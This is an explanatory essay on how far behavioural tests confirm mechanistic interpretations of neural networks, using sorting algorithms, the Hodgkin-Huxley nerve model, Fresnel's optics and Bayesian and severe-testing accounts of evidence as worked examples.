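# Confirming how a learned system works when its behavioural tests succeed

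## What behavioural tests show and what a mechanistic interpretation adds

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chooses. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The network turns an input into an output in stages, called layers. Along with the output, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed. Most language models today are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads and one further block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, for example from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. The block then transforms the information at each position separately.

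Anyone with a copy of a network can read all of its weights and activations exactly and rerun it as often as they like, but they still may not know how it works, because a list of several billion numbers is not an explanation. Researchers therefore study networks in two ways. A behavioural test uses only inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines such a test as picking a finite set of inputs D, running the network f on each input x in D, and recording the pairs (x, f(x)). A mechanistic interpretation is a claim about which internal parts and processes produce a behaviour, and how. Input–output pairs can count for or against this claim, but they don't contain it, because it is about weights and activations.

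### Two programs that sort a list

Two programs each sort a list of numbers into ascending order. The first uses insertion sort, which is roughly how card players sort a hand. It goes through the items from left to right and slides each one back into its place among the items before it. The second uses selection sort. It finds the smallest item in the unsorted part of the list, swaps it to the front of that part, and repeats. On the list 4 2 5 1 3, the contents of memory change as follows.

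| | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 2 5 1 3 | 4 2 5 1 3 |
| After pass 1 | 2 4 5 1 3 | 1 2 5 4 3 |
| After pass 2 | 2 4 5 1 3 | 1 2 5 4 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1 2 4 5 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| After pass 4 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 |

Both programs return 1 2 3 4 5, and they will agree on every other list of plain numbers too. A tester who sees only these outputs faces underdetermination: the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations, here insertion sort and selection sort. Explanations that tie in this way are rival mechanisms. There are far more than two of them. According to LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts*, a chapter of a cognitive science textbook, descriptions of the available sorting methods fill hundreds of pages, and in principle infinitely many algorithms compute any one input–output relation. (In very small neural networks, researchers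 can count the explanations that survive a given set of tests.)

Passed tests provide confirmation, which is evidence that raises the probability of a claim without proving it. A thousand correctly sorted lists make it more probable that the system will sort the next list correctly. They don't change the relative odds that it uses insertion sort or selection sort, because both methods would have produced the same results.

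To shift those odds, the tester needs a discriminating test, one on which the rivals predict different results. Reading the memory after the first pass would work, as the table shows, and so would counting comparisons. On a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons, one for each item after the first, whereas selection sort makes 499,500, because it searches the rest of the list on every pass. The tester could also try an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state to see what effect it has. If the tester pauses both programs after the second pass and overwrites the first item in memory with a 9, selection sort finishes with 9 2 3 4 5, because it never goes back to that position. Insertion sort moves the remaining items past the 9 and finishes with 1 3 9 4 5.

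Some inputs make the two programs produce different outputs. Suppose the items are records with a number and a letter, and the programs sort by number only. Given 2a 2b 1c, insertion sort produces 1c 2a 2b. Selection sort first swaps 1c with 2a, and produces 1c 2b 2a. The programs agreed perfectly on plain numbers, but a tester who never tried records with tied numbers could not have known that the agreement didn't extend to them.

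### Four claims of rising strength

Now replace the programs with a neural network whose task is to sort lists of five different whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose it sorts all 10,000 lists in a test correctly. Someone who reports that "the network can sort" might mean any of four things:

1. The system behaves well on the tested inputs. It sorted these 10,000 lists.
2. It will behave well on specified new inputs. It will sort the remaining lists of this kind, of which there are about nine billion.
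3. It computes a given algorithm, say insertion sort.
4. Given parts carry out the steps. One attention head compares neighbouring items, for instance, and a block in the next layer moves the smaller one forward.

The test record establishes the first claim, barring clerical errors. The second is a prediction, and it depends on whether the network's success had a cause that will still apply to the new lists. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour on a test may work quite differently, one using features that carry over to new cases and the other using accidental regularities in the test material. The prediction matters greatly in practice because a safety claim (a statement that a system will not cause a specified harm under specified conditions) normally covers inputs that nobody has tried.

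The first two claims describe what the network does, and the third describes how it does it. To make the third claim, an analyst needs a mapping, which is a rule that assigns the network's internal states to the variables of the proposed algorithm. For example, a certain activation in layer 2, rounded to a whole number, might stand for the count of items already in order. The sorting programs needed no mapping because a programmer had labelled their variables, whereas a trained network's internal states are unlabelled.

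The fourth claim is usually about a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. In one well-known example, two attention heads let a language model continue a repeated sequence. The first head marks each word with the word before it, and the second uses those marks to find the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared. The third claim could be true and the fourth false if the network runs the proposed algorithm in different parts from those the analyst named.

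Real networks differ in this respect. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. All ten networks answered 91 to 99% of the prompts correctly. The researchers then used a technique known as patching, in which they overwrote the outputs of chosen attention heads at the last word of a prompt with the values those heads take on a different prompt. If the network then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time, they counted the chosen heads as carrying the answer.

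One head was enough in two of the ten runs. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the remaining run the smallest sufficient set the search found had five. A one-head explanation of this task is therefore wrong for eight of the ten networks, although their scores are similar.

The finding bears less directly on the third claim. A computation that takes place in one head in one network may be spread across three heads in another, in which case the algorithm is the same and only its distribution across heads differs. The ten networks also did not behave identically, since their accuracies ranged from 91 to 99%, and they may have made different mistakes.

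### What Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of an explanation

Researchers differ in how much they require of a mechanistic account. Barez and colleagues require it to engage with the network's internal parts and to base causal claims on interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

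A model-level explanation covers only the network. The chatbot people use is a larger system that also includes a rule for picking each word from the network's output, and often search tools or other models. Capability evaluations usually measure this larger system, so a test score and a mechanistic interpretation can describe different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the network may not be enough to explain a system with many components around it.

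An ontic explanation refers to things that are really there, not idealisations that merely help people predict. "The network tries to keep the list tidy" might predict a sorter's outputs well, but it would not be ontic. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows every step of the process from input to output. A correlation is not enough, because an attention head that becomes active whenever a name repeats may have no influence on the answer. A statement of purpose is also not enough, just as "the heart is for pumping blood" doesn't explain how the heart pumps. An explanation is falsifiable if some obtainable result would count against it. For example, someone who believes that the hidden program is insertion sort can test this by overwriting an item with a 9.

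Read literally, the definition requires an account with no gaps, and few existing results meet it. Barez and colleagues observe that analyses often identify one real causal pathway, such as a block that retrieves facts about Paris, without finding the others that contribute to the same behaviour. The definition seems more useful as a goal than as a minimum standard.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate state it gives for each layer, s<sub>i</sub>, closely matches the network's actual activations at that layer, x<sub>i</sub>. For example, insertion sort is a behaviourally faithful explanation of a program that runs selection sort on plain numbers, but it gets the intermediate states wrong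 at the first pass. Behavioural faithfulness on the tested inputs supports at most the first two claims. Explanatory faithfulness requires something close to the fourth, because it ties the stages of the explanation to particular layers. The definition does not specify how close the match must be or how to measure it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the right precision depends on the explanation's purpose. Guaranteeing something about a critical system requires a closer match than steering a model roughly.

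### Errors as evidence about the mechanism

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, consider it misleading at best to assign behavioural tests to the first two claims and internal access to the other two. They grant that success at a task does not reveal which algorithm is at work, since many algorithms can solve the same task. But they argue that behavioural evidence includes much more than success. Researchers who intervene on a component learn what it does by watching the output, so work on mechanisms already depends on behaviour. Careful observation of behaviour also establishes what there is to explain. Behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms, such as odd results in edge cases and patterns of breakdown, can also narrow down the possible mechanisms before anyone looks inside the system.

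Psychologists have long had little choice but to infer how people think from how they behave. The LibreTexts chapter gives the example of a sealed calculator that takes steadily longer over 9 × 1, 9 × 2, 9 × 3 and so on, which suggests that it multiplies by repeated addition. Mistakes are also informative, because every correct method gives the same right answer but the wrong answers depend on the method. People who do sums in their heads under strain may forget to carry a digit, which is evidence that they work column by column. Someone who pictures an abacus would make different mistakes.

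The same reasoning applies to language models. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend studying models through their ordinary inputs and outputs. They cite a finding by McCoy and colleagues that a model could decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding them. Encoding and decoding are the same operation run in opposite directions, so a model that shifted letters by a general rule could presumably do both. The result is evidence against that mechanism, but it doesn't show what the model does instead.

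Changing the test conditions can reveal as much about how a system works as its mistakes can. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), which argues that evaluators should study how AI agents act as well as what they achieve, describes work by Raffin and colleagues on controllers for robot locomotion. Some controllers were learned policies that use sensor readings, and others were simple oscillators that produce a rhythm without reading any sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. Under sensor noise, the learned policies got sharply worse while the oscillators kept working. This single change showed whether a controller used its sensors, which is a fact about its internal workings.

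Williams and colleagues are right about all such cases, including the tied records in the sorting example. However, their argument applies only when the rivals behave differently somewhere the tester can look. Two networks built by He and colleagues do not meet this condition. One is a recurrent network whose four noisy units feed back into one another, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only one way. For every input, the two networks give each output, errors included, with exactly the same probability at the moment the response is due. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that moment therefore cannot distinguish them, however many are run. Recordings from inside the network can. With readings from one interior unit, the evidence favours the true network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and with readings from all four units it does so after about four.

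## Separating the equations from what they are said to describe

He and colleagues could tell their two networks apart by their interior units because each rival account specified how those units behave. Many proposed explanations are vague about this, so the first step in confirming one is to write it as two claims. The first is a formal description, the equations or algorithm used to describe the system, without any claim about what physically implements them. The second is a physical interpretation, the claim that the terms of the description stand for particular real parts or processes, which in a neural network would be particular weights and activations.

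A famous case from the study of nerves shows why the separation matters. The equations were very successful, but the two men who wrote them insisted that this success did not confirm the mechanism they had in mind.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse

A nerve cell sends signals along a thin fibre, the axon, as brief spikes in voltage. At rest, the inside of a squid's axon is about 65 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. During a spike, sodium ions flow in and make the inside briefly positive, and then potassium ions flow out and bring the voltage back down. In the late 1940s Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured these currents in the squid's giant axon. They used a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value and records the current needed to keep it there. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its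 Application to Conduction*, put the results into one equation for the total current I through a square centimetre of membrane:

I = C<sub>M</sub> dV/dt + g<sub>K</sub>n⁴(V − V<sub>K</sub>) + g<sub>Na</sub>m³h(V − V<sub>Na</sub>) + g<sub>l</sub>(V − V<sub>l</sub>)

The four terms are four currents that flow side by side.

- C<sub>M</sub> dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane. V is the distance of the voltage from its resting value, dV/dt is the speed at which it changes, and C<sub>M</sub> is the membrane's capacity to store charge.
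- g<sub>K</sub>n⁴(V − V<sub>K</sub>) is the potassium current. At V<sub>K</sub> potassium has no net tendency to flow either way, so V − V<sub>K</sub> measures the push on the ions. The constant g<sub>K</sub> is the membrane's largest possible conductance for potassium (how easily the ions can cross), and n, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much of it is available.
- g<sub>Na</sub>m³h(V − V<sub>Na</sub>) is the sodium current. It has two variables of this kind, because sodium conductance rises and then falls again even if the voltage stays up. The variable m accounts for the rise and h for the fall.
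- g<sub>l</sub>(V − V<sub>l</sub>) is a small leak of other ions.

Each of n, m and h follows a gating equation of the same form. For n it is:

dn/dt = α<sub>n</sub>(1 − n) − β<sub>n</sub>n

Here α<sub>n</sub> is the rate that pushes n towards 1 and β<sub>n</sub> the rate that pushes it towards 0. Both depend only on the voltage at that moment. At a constant voltage, n settles at α<sub>n</sub>/(α<sub>n</sub> + β<sub>n</sub>). In one axon with the voltage 100 mV above rest, α<sub>n</sub> was 0.866 and β<sub>n</sub> 0.043 per millisecond, so n rose from its resting value of 0.315 and settled at 0.953. The potassium conductance as a fraction of its maximum is n⁴, so it rose from about 1% to about 82%.

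The fourth power is there to reproduce a delay. After the voltage jumps, potassium conductance rises slowly at first and then faster, but when the voltage drops back, conductance falls at once. Suppose n starts at 0 and closes 63% of its remaining distance to 1 every millisecond. After half a millisecond, n has reached 0.39, but n⁴ is still only 0.02. When n falls again, n⁴ falls without this delay.

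Hodgkin and Huxley fitted all this to voltage-clamp records, in which the voltage cannot spike because the device holds it constant. They then used the equations to calculate what an unclamped axon would do. The university's computer was under repair, so Huxley did the sums on a hand-cranked calculator. According to The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (2022), calculating a spike took about eight hours if the whole membrane fired together and three weeks if the spike travelled along the axon.

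The calculated spikes had about the right height, shape and duration. The travelling spike moved at 18.8 metres per second, against 21.2 in the real axon. The equations also reproduced the short period after a spike in which the nerve cannot fire again, and an odd effect in which a nerve fires when an inward current stops. However, the calculated peaks were too sharp, and too much potassium crossed the membrane in each impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain. Still, they had predicted a wide range of new phenomena without adjusting the equations to fit any of them, which is much harder than fitting a curve to existing data.

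They warned that these successes were no evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time. Equations of a very different form, they wrote, could no doubt have fitted the voltage-clamp data equally well, and would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour just as well. They had a tentative mechanism in mind, but denied that the equations' success counted as evidence for it.

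They had started from the idea that sodium crosses the membrane bound to a negatively charged carrier molecule. This model agreed reasonably well with the measured relation between sodium current and voltage shortly after a voltage step. But if carriers moved inwards in the required numbers, their own charge would produce a large outward current before any sodium came in, and the recordings showed no sign of one. This was a discriminating test in the sense of the previous section, and the detailed carrier model failed it.

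### Four particles in the membrane

Hodgkin and Huxley instead offered a physical interpretation of n⁴. They supposed that potassium ions can cross at a given spot only when four similar charged particles are all in a certain position there, and that n is the proportion of particles in that position. If the particles move independently, the chance that all four are in place is n⁴. This would explain the delay, because all four have to arrive before any potassium can cross, whereas a single departure is enough to stop the flow. They interpreted m³h in the same way, as three activating particles and one that blocks.

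Nobody had observed n, however. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated its settled values by dividing the measured conductance by its maximum and taking the fourth root. With a sixth power, the same recordings would have given n at rest as 0.46 instead of 0.315, and the equation would most naturally have been interpreted as describing six particles. They remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication. The number of particles therefore depended partly on a wish to keep the arithmetic manageable.

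Later research on ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane, made it possible to test parts of this picture separately. In 1973 Armstrong and Bezanilla confirmed that charged parts move by recording the tiny current they produce in the squid axon. This current is about 2% of the maximum sodium current (Catacuzzeno, Conti and Franciolini, 2023, *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*). Hodgkin and Huxley had looked for it without success and concluded that it could hardly exceed a few per cent. The number four also turned up in the potassium channel, which typically consists of four subunits, each with a positively charged segment that acts as a voltage sensor (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022, *The 70-year search for the voltage-sensing mechanism of ion channels*). When researchers replaced some of the equivalent charges in a sodium channel with neutral or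 negative ones, the channel became less sensitive to voltage.

Other parts of the picture were wrong. The 1952 particles have two positions, but the real sensors pass through at least three states. They move independently for much of the way, then cooperate strongly in the final step that opens the channel. If three independent particles controlled a sodium channel and any one of them could close it, then after the voltage drops, the sodium current should die away three times as fast as the current from the particles themselves. Catacuzzeno and colleagues report that the ratio was rarely above 1.2. Blocking does occur, but it depends on voltage through its coupling to the opening process, not through a separate voltage-driven particle as in the 1952 model. Hodgkin and Huxley's estimates of the charge that must move to open a channel were also low, at about 4.5 elementary charges for potassium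 and 6 for sodium, though they presented these as minimums. Later measurements gave 12 to 16.

Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call the exponent of four a remarkable prediction, whereas Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls the match between the equations and the channels imperfect and "merely fortuitous". Craver seems closer to the truth about the number itself. The Physiological Society notes that raising n to the power 25 gives a better fit to a delay that Cole and Moore studied in 1960, but no potassium channel has 25 subunits, so choosing the exponent by fit alone would have led away from the right number. The prediction of moving charges is more impressive because it had support that doesn't depend on the exponent. Sodium conductance rises almost threefold for every 4 mV, and Hodgkin and Huxley argued that electrically neutral molecules would be very unlikely to respond so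 sharply to voltage.

### Do the equations explain the impulse?

Philosophers have disagreed for about two decades over whether the model explains the nerve impulse or only predicts it. Craver denies that the equations alone explain it. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets without showing why they move. His main argument is that an equation relates quantities without indicating which are causes. You can use the formula for a pendulum to calculate the period from the length or the length from the period, but you need information from outside the formula to know that the length determines the period. In his view, the equations for n, m and h explain even less, because they describe how the conductances change but not why. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that a lookup table of conductances would have produced the same behaviour.

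Hodgkin and Huxley knew that ions cross the membrane and that changes in permeability produce the spike, and Craver accepts that this background is a partial explanation. He wants a full explanation for practical reasons. Knowing why the equations hold also makes it possible to tell when they will stop holding, which gives more control over the system.

Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, replies that Hodgkin and Huxley interpreted the model causally from the start. They wrote that sodium entry "causes the rising phase" of the spike, and many of the model's terms correspond to things an experimenter can change. Altering the sodium in the surrounding seawater, for example, changes only the sodium current. The separate variable h implies that someone could remove the blocking process and leave the rest intact, and in 1973 Armstrong, Bezanilla and Rojas did this with an enzyme. The model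 was wrong to make blocking depend directly on voltage, but Pence counts this error in his favour, since a model that described no mechanism could not have been wrong about it. He takes the 1952 warning to mean only that the data of the time were not enough to choose between this model and alternatives.

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, defends the model differently. He thinks it leaves out molecular detail on purpose, to show how a great many small events add up to one smooth spike. It requires only that the membrane contain many separate gates, each either open or closed, whose chance of opening depends on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this. They had found no trace of a carrier current, and temperature strongly affected how fast conductance rose but had little effect on its maximum. Stronger evidence came when Sigworth and Neher (1980) recorded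 from single sodium channels. Each channel jumped at random between open and closed, and the sum of several hundred recordings resembled the current of a whole cell. They did not need to know what a channel looks like. Levy also points out that, in the sentence after their famous warning, Hodgkin and Huxley call permeability changes "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena.

Singam and Saraswat side with Craver in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?* They argue that causal claims count as explanatory because they allow control, and that this leads back to mechanisms. But the two sides in this continuing debate are often judging different physical interpretations of the same equations, and these interpretations had very different levels of support.

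| Physical interpretation | Evidence in 1952 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage changes the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium, and this produces the spike | Experiments that controlled the voltage and changed the sodium outside the axon | Confirmed |
| The membrane has many separate gates, each open or closed | No carrier current; effects of temperature | Confirmed by recordings from single channels |
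| Four independent particles, each with two positions, control each potassium gate | The fit of n⁴ | Four subunits, but more than two states and a cooperative final step |

Pence and Levy are right that Hodgkin and Huxley had established the first interpretation and had grounds for the second. Craver is right about the third, which is the one the warning concerns. Experiments that changed the system or tested for a specific side effect supported the first two interpretations. Only the success of the equations supported the third, and parts of it turned out to be false.

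### Fresnel's equations and the ether

The opposite can also happen, with equations surviving after scientists give up the physical interpretation that came with them. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. He treated light as a sideways vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that supposedly filled all space. If light arrives at angle i (measured from a line perpendicular to the surface) and continues into the glass at angle r, the size of the reflected vibration relative to the incoming one is, leaving aside the sign:

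sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) for light polarised at right angles to the plane of the rays

tan(i − r)/tan(i + r) for light polarised in that plane

Squaring these ratios gives the share of the light's energy that the surface reflects. When light hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, and the shares are about 9% and 1%. When i is about 56 degrees, i and r add up to 90 degrees, the second ratio falls to zero, and the glass reflects none of the light polarised in the plane of the rays.

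Physicists still use these equations, but no longer believe in Fresnel's ether. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the 1860s, light is an electromagnetic wave, and the same ratios follow from how electric and magnetic fields behave at a boundary. The quantity Fresnel took to be the size of a mechanical vibration is, in Maxwell's theory, the strength of an oscillating electric field.

The philosopher John Worrall drew a general conclusion from this case in *Structural Realism* (1989). He wanted to accommodate two opposing arguments. If a theory predicts very well, it would seem a miracle for it to be entirely wrong. Yet scientists later abandoned the basic entities of many successful theories. Worrall's answer, which he traced to Henri Poincaré, was that Fresnel was right about the structure of light, meaning the relations that the equations express, but wrong about what light is. On this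 view, called structural realism, a theory's success gives good reason to believe in the structure it describes but not in its account of what has that structure. Worrall acknowledged that the Fresnel case is unusual, because old equations more often survive only as an approximation to the new ones.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued for constructive empiricism, the view that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, or correct about everything observable. This belief goes beyond the data, since it covers observable events that nobody has observed or ever will, but it does not extend to unobservable structure. A constructive empiricist could use Hodgkin and Huxley's equations and remain agnostic about gates, particles and anything else in the membrane that people cannot perceive.

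Worrall's advice is harder to apply than it looks, because a theory's structure doesn't show which of its parts will last. In 1952, the division of the membrane current into sodium and potassium currents and the independent blocking variable h were both parts of a successful equation. Neuroscientists still use the division and extend it to other neurons by adding further currents, but the independent variable h has not lasted as an account of the channel.

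In *Fresnel's Laws, Ceteris Paribus* (2017), the historian Aaron Sidney Wright also corrects the usual account of light in this debate, in which Maxwell or his followers replaced the ether with a field that needed no medium. Wright argues that they went on believing in an ether, and that the break came only after Einstein's work of 1905. Fresnel's equations survived that break, but showing this requires following them into modern optics, where they hold only under certain conditions. Very intense laser light, for instance, can change how a material responds to it. Wright's account still supports Worrall's view that structure can outlast a change in what physicists think exists, but it means that a claim about surviving structure has to state the conditions under which the equations hold.

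### The same separation in a network

Suppose an analyst proposes that the sorting network from the previous section runs insertion sort. This involves two claims. The first is that insertion sort gives the same outputs as the network over a stated range of lists. The second is that the algorithm's variables, such as the contents of the list after each pass, correspond to particular activations. The network's 10,000 correct answers support the first claim, but they don't favour insertion sort over selection sort.

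To test the second claim, the analyst has to state it in enough detail that it could fail. For example, the claim might be that a fixed calculation on certain activations in layer 2 gives the second item of the list after the second pass. For the input 4 2 5 1 3, that item is 4 in insertion sort and 2 in selection sort, so the calculated value can support one over the other. The analyst must get this value from the activations. If it comes from running insertion sort on the input, the result depends on the assumption being tested, as it does when the analyst finds n by taking the fourth root of the conductance.

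The variables also need to be judged separately, as the parts of the 1952 picture did. An analyst may find good evidence that one group of activations holds the smallest item so far, but no evidence that anything in the network counts the passes. Reporting that "the network implements insertion sort" would then make the unsupported part seem as credible as the supported one.

Networks are in one way easier to study than nerves, because researchers can inspect a network's activations from the start, while Hodgkin and Huxley's successors needed two decades to record the current from the moving charges. But a potassium channel is a distinct protein, and biologists could count its subunits without using the equations. In a network, the analyst has to choose how the algorithm maps onto the network's parts, and with enough freedom in that choice, can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

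## How much a passed test confirms

With so much freedom in choosing a mapping, an analyst needs to know how strong the evidence for it is. The same question arises earlier, for the behavioural tests that usually come first, and probability theory offers a numerical answer. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. By Bayes's theorem, a basic rule of probability, anyone who learns the result should multiply the odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio:

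odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times as favourable, and a ratio of 1 leaves them where they were.

### Three hypotheses about the sorting network

Suppose an analyst considers three hypotheses about the sorting network. Mechanism A is insertion sort and mechanism B is selection sort. "No real competence" covers every way of getting lists right without a general method, such as having memorised similar ones. The analyst assigns these prior probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, in that order. The network then takes a test, which it passes if it sorts at least 990 of 1,000 new lists correctly. The numbers are illustrative.

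| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | No real competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of passing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Product of the two | 0.285 | 0.190 | 0.050 |
| Probability after a pass | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.525, and dividing each by this sum gives the last row. The probability that the network has a real sorting method, A or B, rises from 0.50 to about 0.90, so the test confirms competence. The probability of insertion sort rises from 0.30 to 0.54, but that of selection sort rises by the same factor. The odds of A against B therefore stay at 3 to 2, and the test isn't evidence for insertion sort over selection sort.

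Each time the network passes such a test, "no real competence" becomes less probable, and the probability taken from it is split between A and B in the ratio 3 to 2. The probability of A therefore cannot exceed 0.60, however many of these tests the network passes.

In *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance*, Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues (2020) state the general rule that data do not change the relative plausibility of two models that predicted them equally well. In their example, two weather forecasters disagree about the chances of rain, overcast skies and sunshine, but both give partly cloudy skies a 40% chance. A partly cloudy day is then no evidence about which forecaster is better, although any other weather would be. Likewise, a test that could distinguish two mechanisms may produce a result that both predicted equally well.

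To distinguish A from B, the analyst searches the activations for the partly sorted list that insertion sort would hold after its second pass. If the network runs insertion sort, the analyst finds this list with probability 0.9. Under either alternative, the analyst still has a 0.2 chance of finding something that looks like it. The likelihood ratio of A to B is therefore 4.5, and finding the list raises the probability of A to about 0.84, with B at 0.12 and "no real competence" at 0.03. The odds of A against B are now almost 7 to 1. If the search had failed, the probability of A would have dropped to 0.13.

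### Where the probabilities come from

This calculation depends entirely on numbers that analysts seldom know well. One is the 0.95, a competent system's chance of passing, which is below 1 because a system can have a capacity and still fail a test of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows itself on one occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may fail a test of that understanding because the wording confused her. A language model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. According to the paper, neither a single pass nor a single failure therefore establishes whether a system has the capacity.

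The 0.10 probability that a network without the competence passes matters even more. If the training data had included the test lists, that probability might be 0.90, and a pass would then raise the probability of competence only from 0.50 to 0.51. One way to check the figure is to build a system that lacks the competence and test it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AI systems have human-like mental abilities, includes such demonstrations, in which non-cognitive systems produce the same outputs or reach the same benchmark score.

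The 3 to 2 odds between A and B came from the analyst's judgement before the sorting test, and the test did not change them. An analyst who started at 1 to 1 would have ended at 1 to 1. People often justify such starting odds by saying that one explanation is simpler, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. One could count the entities an explanation refers to, measure the length of its description, or find the length of the shortest program that generates it.

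They also distinguish an explanation's accuracy from its fruitfulness. Accuracy is the probability the explanation gives to the data the analyst fitted it to, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that were not available at the time. The worry that an analyst can improve accuracy by adjusting the explanation until it fits is central to a rival account of evidence, which assigns no probabilities to hypotheses.

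### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks scientists should ask how well a test has probed a claim for errors, a separate question from how probable the claim is. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to count as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must be severe, meaning there is a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false.

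How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. In Mayo's example, an inspector measures the temperature of some water 100 times and gets an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true mean were 150, about 98% of such samples would have had a lower average, so the claim that the mean is above 150 has passed a severe test. The figure is 84% for the claim that the mean is above 151, but only 16% for the claim that it is above 153, so the same measurements are poor evidence for that last claim.

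By this standard the sorting test is not a severe test of the claim that the network runs insertion sort, because a network running selection sort would have passed it 95% of the time. It is a fairly severe test of the weaker claim that the network has some sorting method, because a network without one would have failed 90% of the time. The search of the activations is a better test of insertion sort, because it would have failed 80% of the time if either alternative were true. So far the two accounts agree about which evidence is good, although Mayo would not report the 0.84.

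Mayo and Bayesians can also agree that a match is weak evidence when the analyst has searched too freely. Suppose the analyst tries twenty mappings, each with an independent 0.2 chance of a false match. At least one will match about 99% of the time even if the network runs something else. Mayo compares this to a marksman who shoots first and then draws a circle around the closest bullet holes. A Bayesian who considers only the successful mapping still gets a ratio of 4.5. If the analyst reports the failures too, the Bayesian can instead calculate the ratio for at least one match in twenty, which is barely above 1.

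The disagreement is about whether the plan for collecting data affects the strength of the evidence. A researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks statistically significant will eventually reject a hypothesis even if it is true. Mayo holds that this weakens the evidence, but the likelihood ratio for a given set of data is the same whether or not the researcher planned to stop there. Mayo grants that the danger is limited when there are exactly two fully specified hypotheses, chosen in advance, and one of them is true. The chance of getting a ratio above 20 in favour of the false one is then at most 5%. The two small networks that He and colleagues built meet these conditions, because the researchers knew that the data came from one or the other. An analyst studying a trained network rarely has only two candidate hypotheses.

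Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, reply that Bayesians can value severe tests too. In their view, a test is severe when the hypothesis makes a specific, risky prediction, because such predictions can be expected to produce extreme likelihood ratios. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one theory predicts rain on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days would satisfy the first prediction, but only one would satisfy the second. For the same reason, an analyst should predict the exact contents of the activations and not just "a partly sorted list".

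Mayo answers that a hypothesis can easily win such a comparison if its competitor is bad enough. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it is infinitely strong evidence for "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis, but it does very little to rule out 30% or 60%. The sorting example has the same weakness if its three hypotheses leave something out. Suppose the analyst had moved 0.10 of the prior probability from "no real competence" to a mechanism C that predicts both results as well as A does. After the same two tests, A's probability would be 0.66 and C's would be 0.22. An analyst who never thought of C would still calculate 0.84 for A.

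Mayo's own requirement becomes very demanding if it covers rivals that nobody has thought of. In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, Roberts (2013) argues that no test Newton's theory of gravity ever passed was severe, because general relativity predicts the same results to within the measurement error of the time, even if Einstein had not yet proposed it. Roberts also constructs such rivals by adding to any general theory a field that is too weak to notice wherever anyone has made a measurement but has large effects elsewhere. A neural network version would be a mechanism that runs insertion sort on every list of the kinds tested so far and does something else on other lists.

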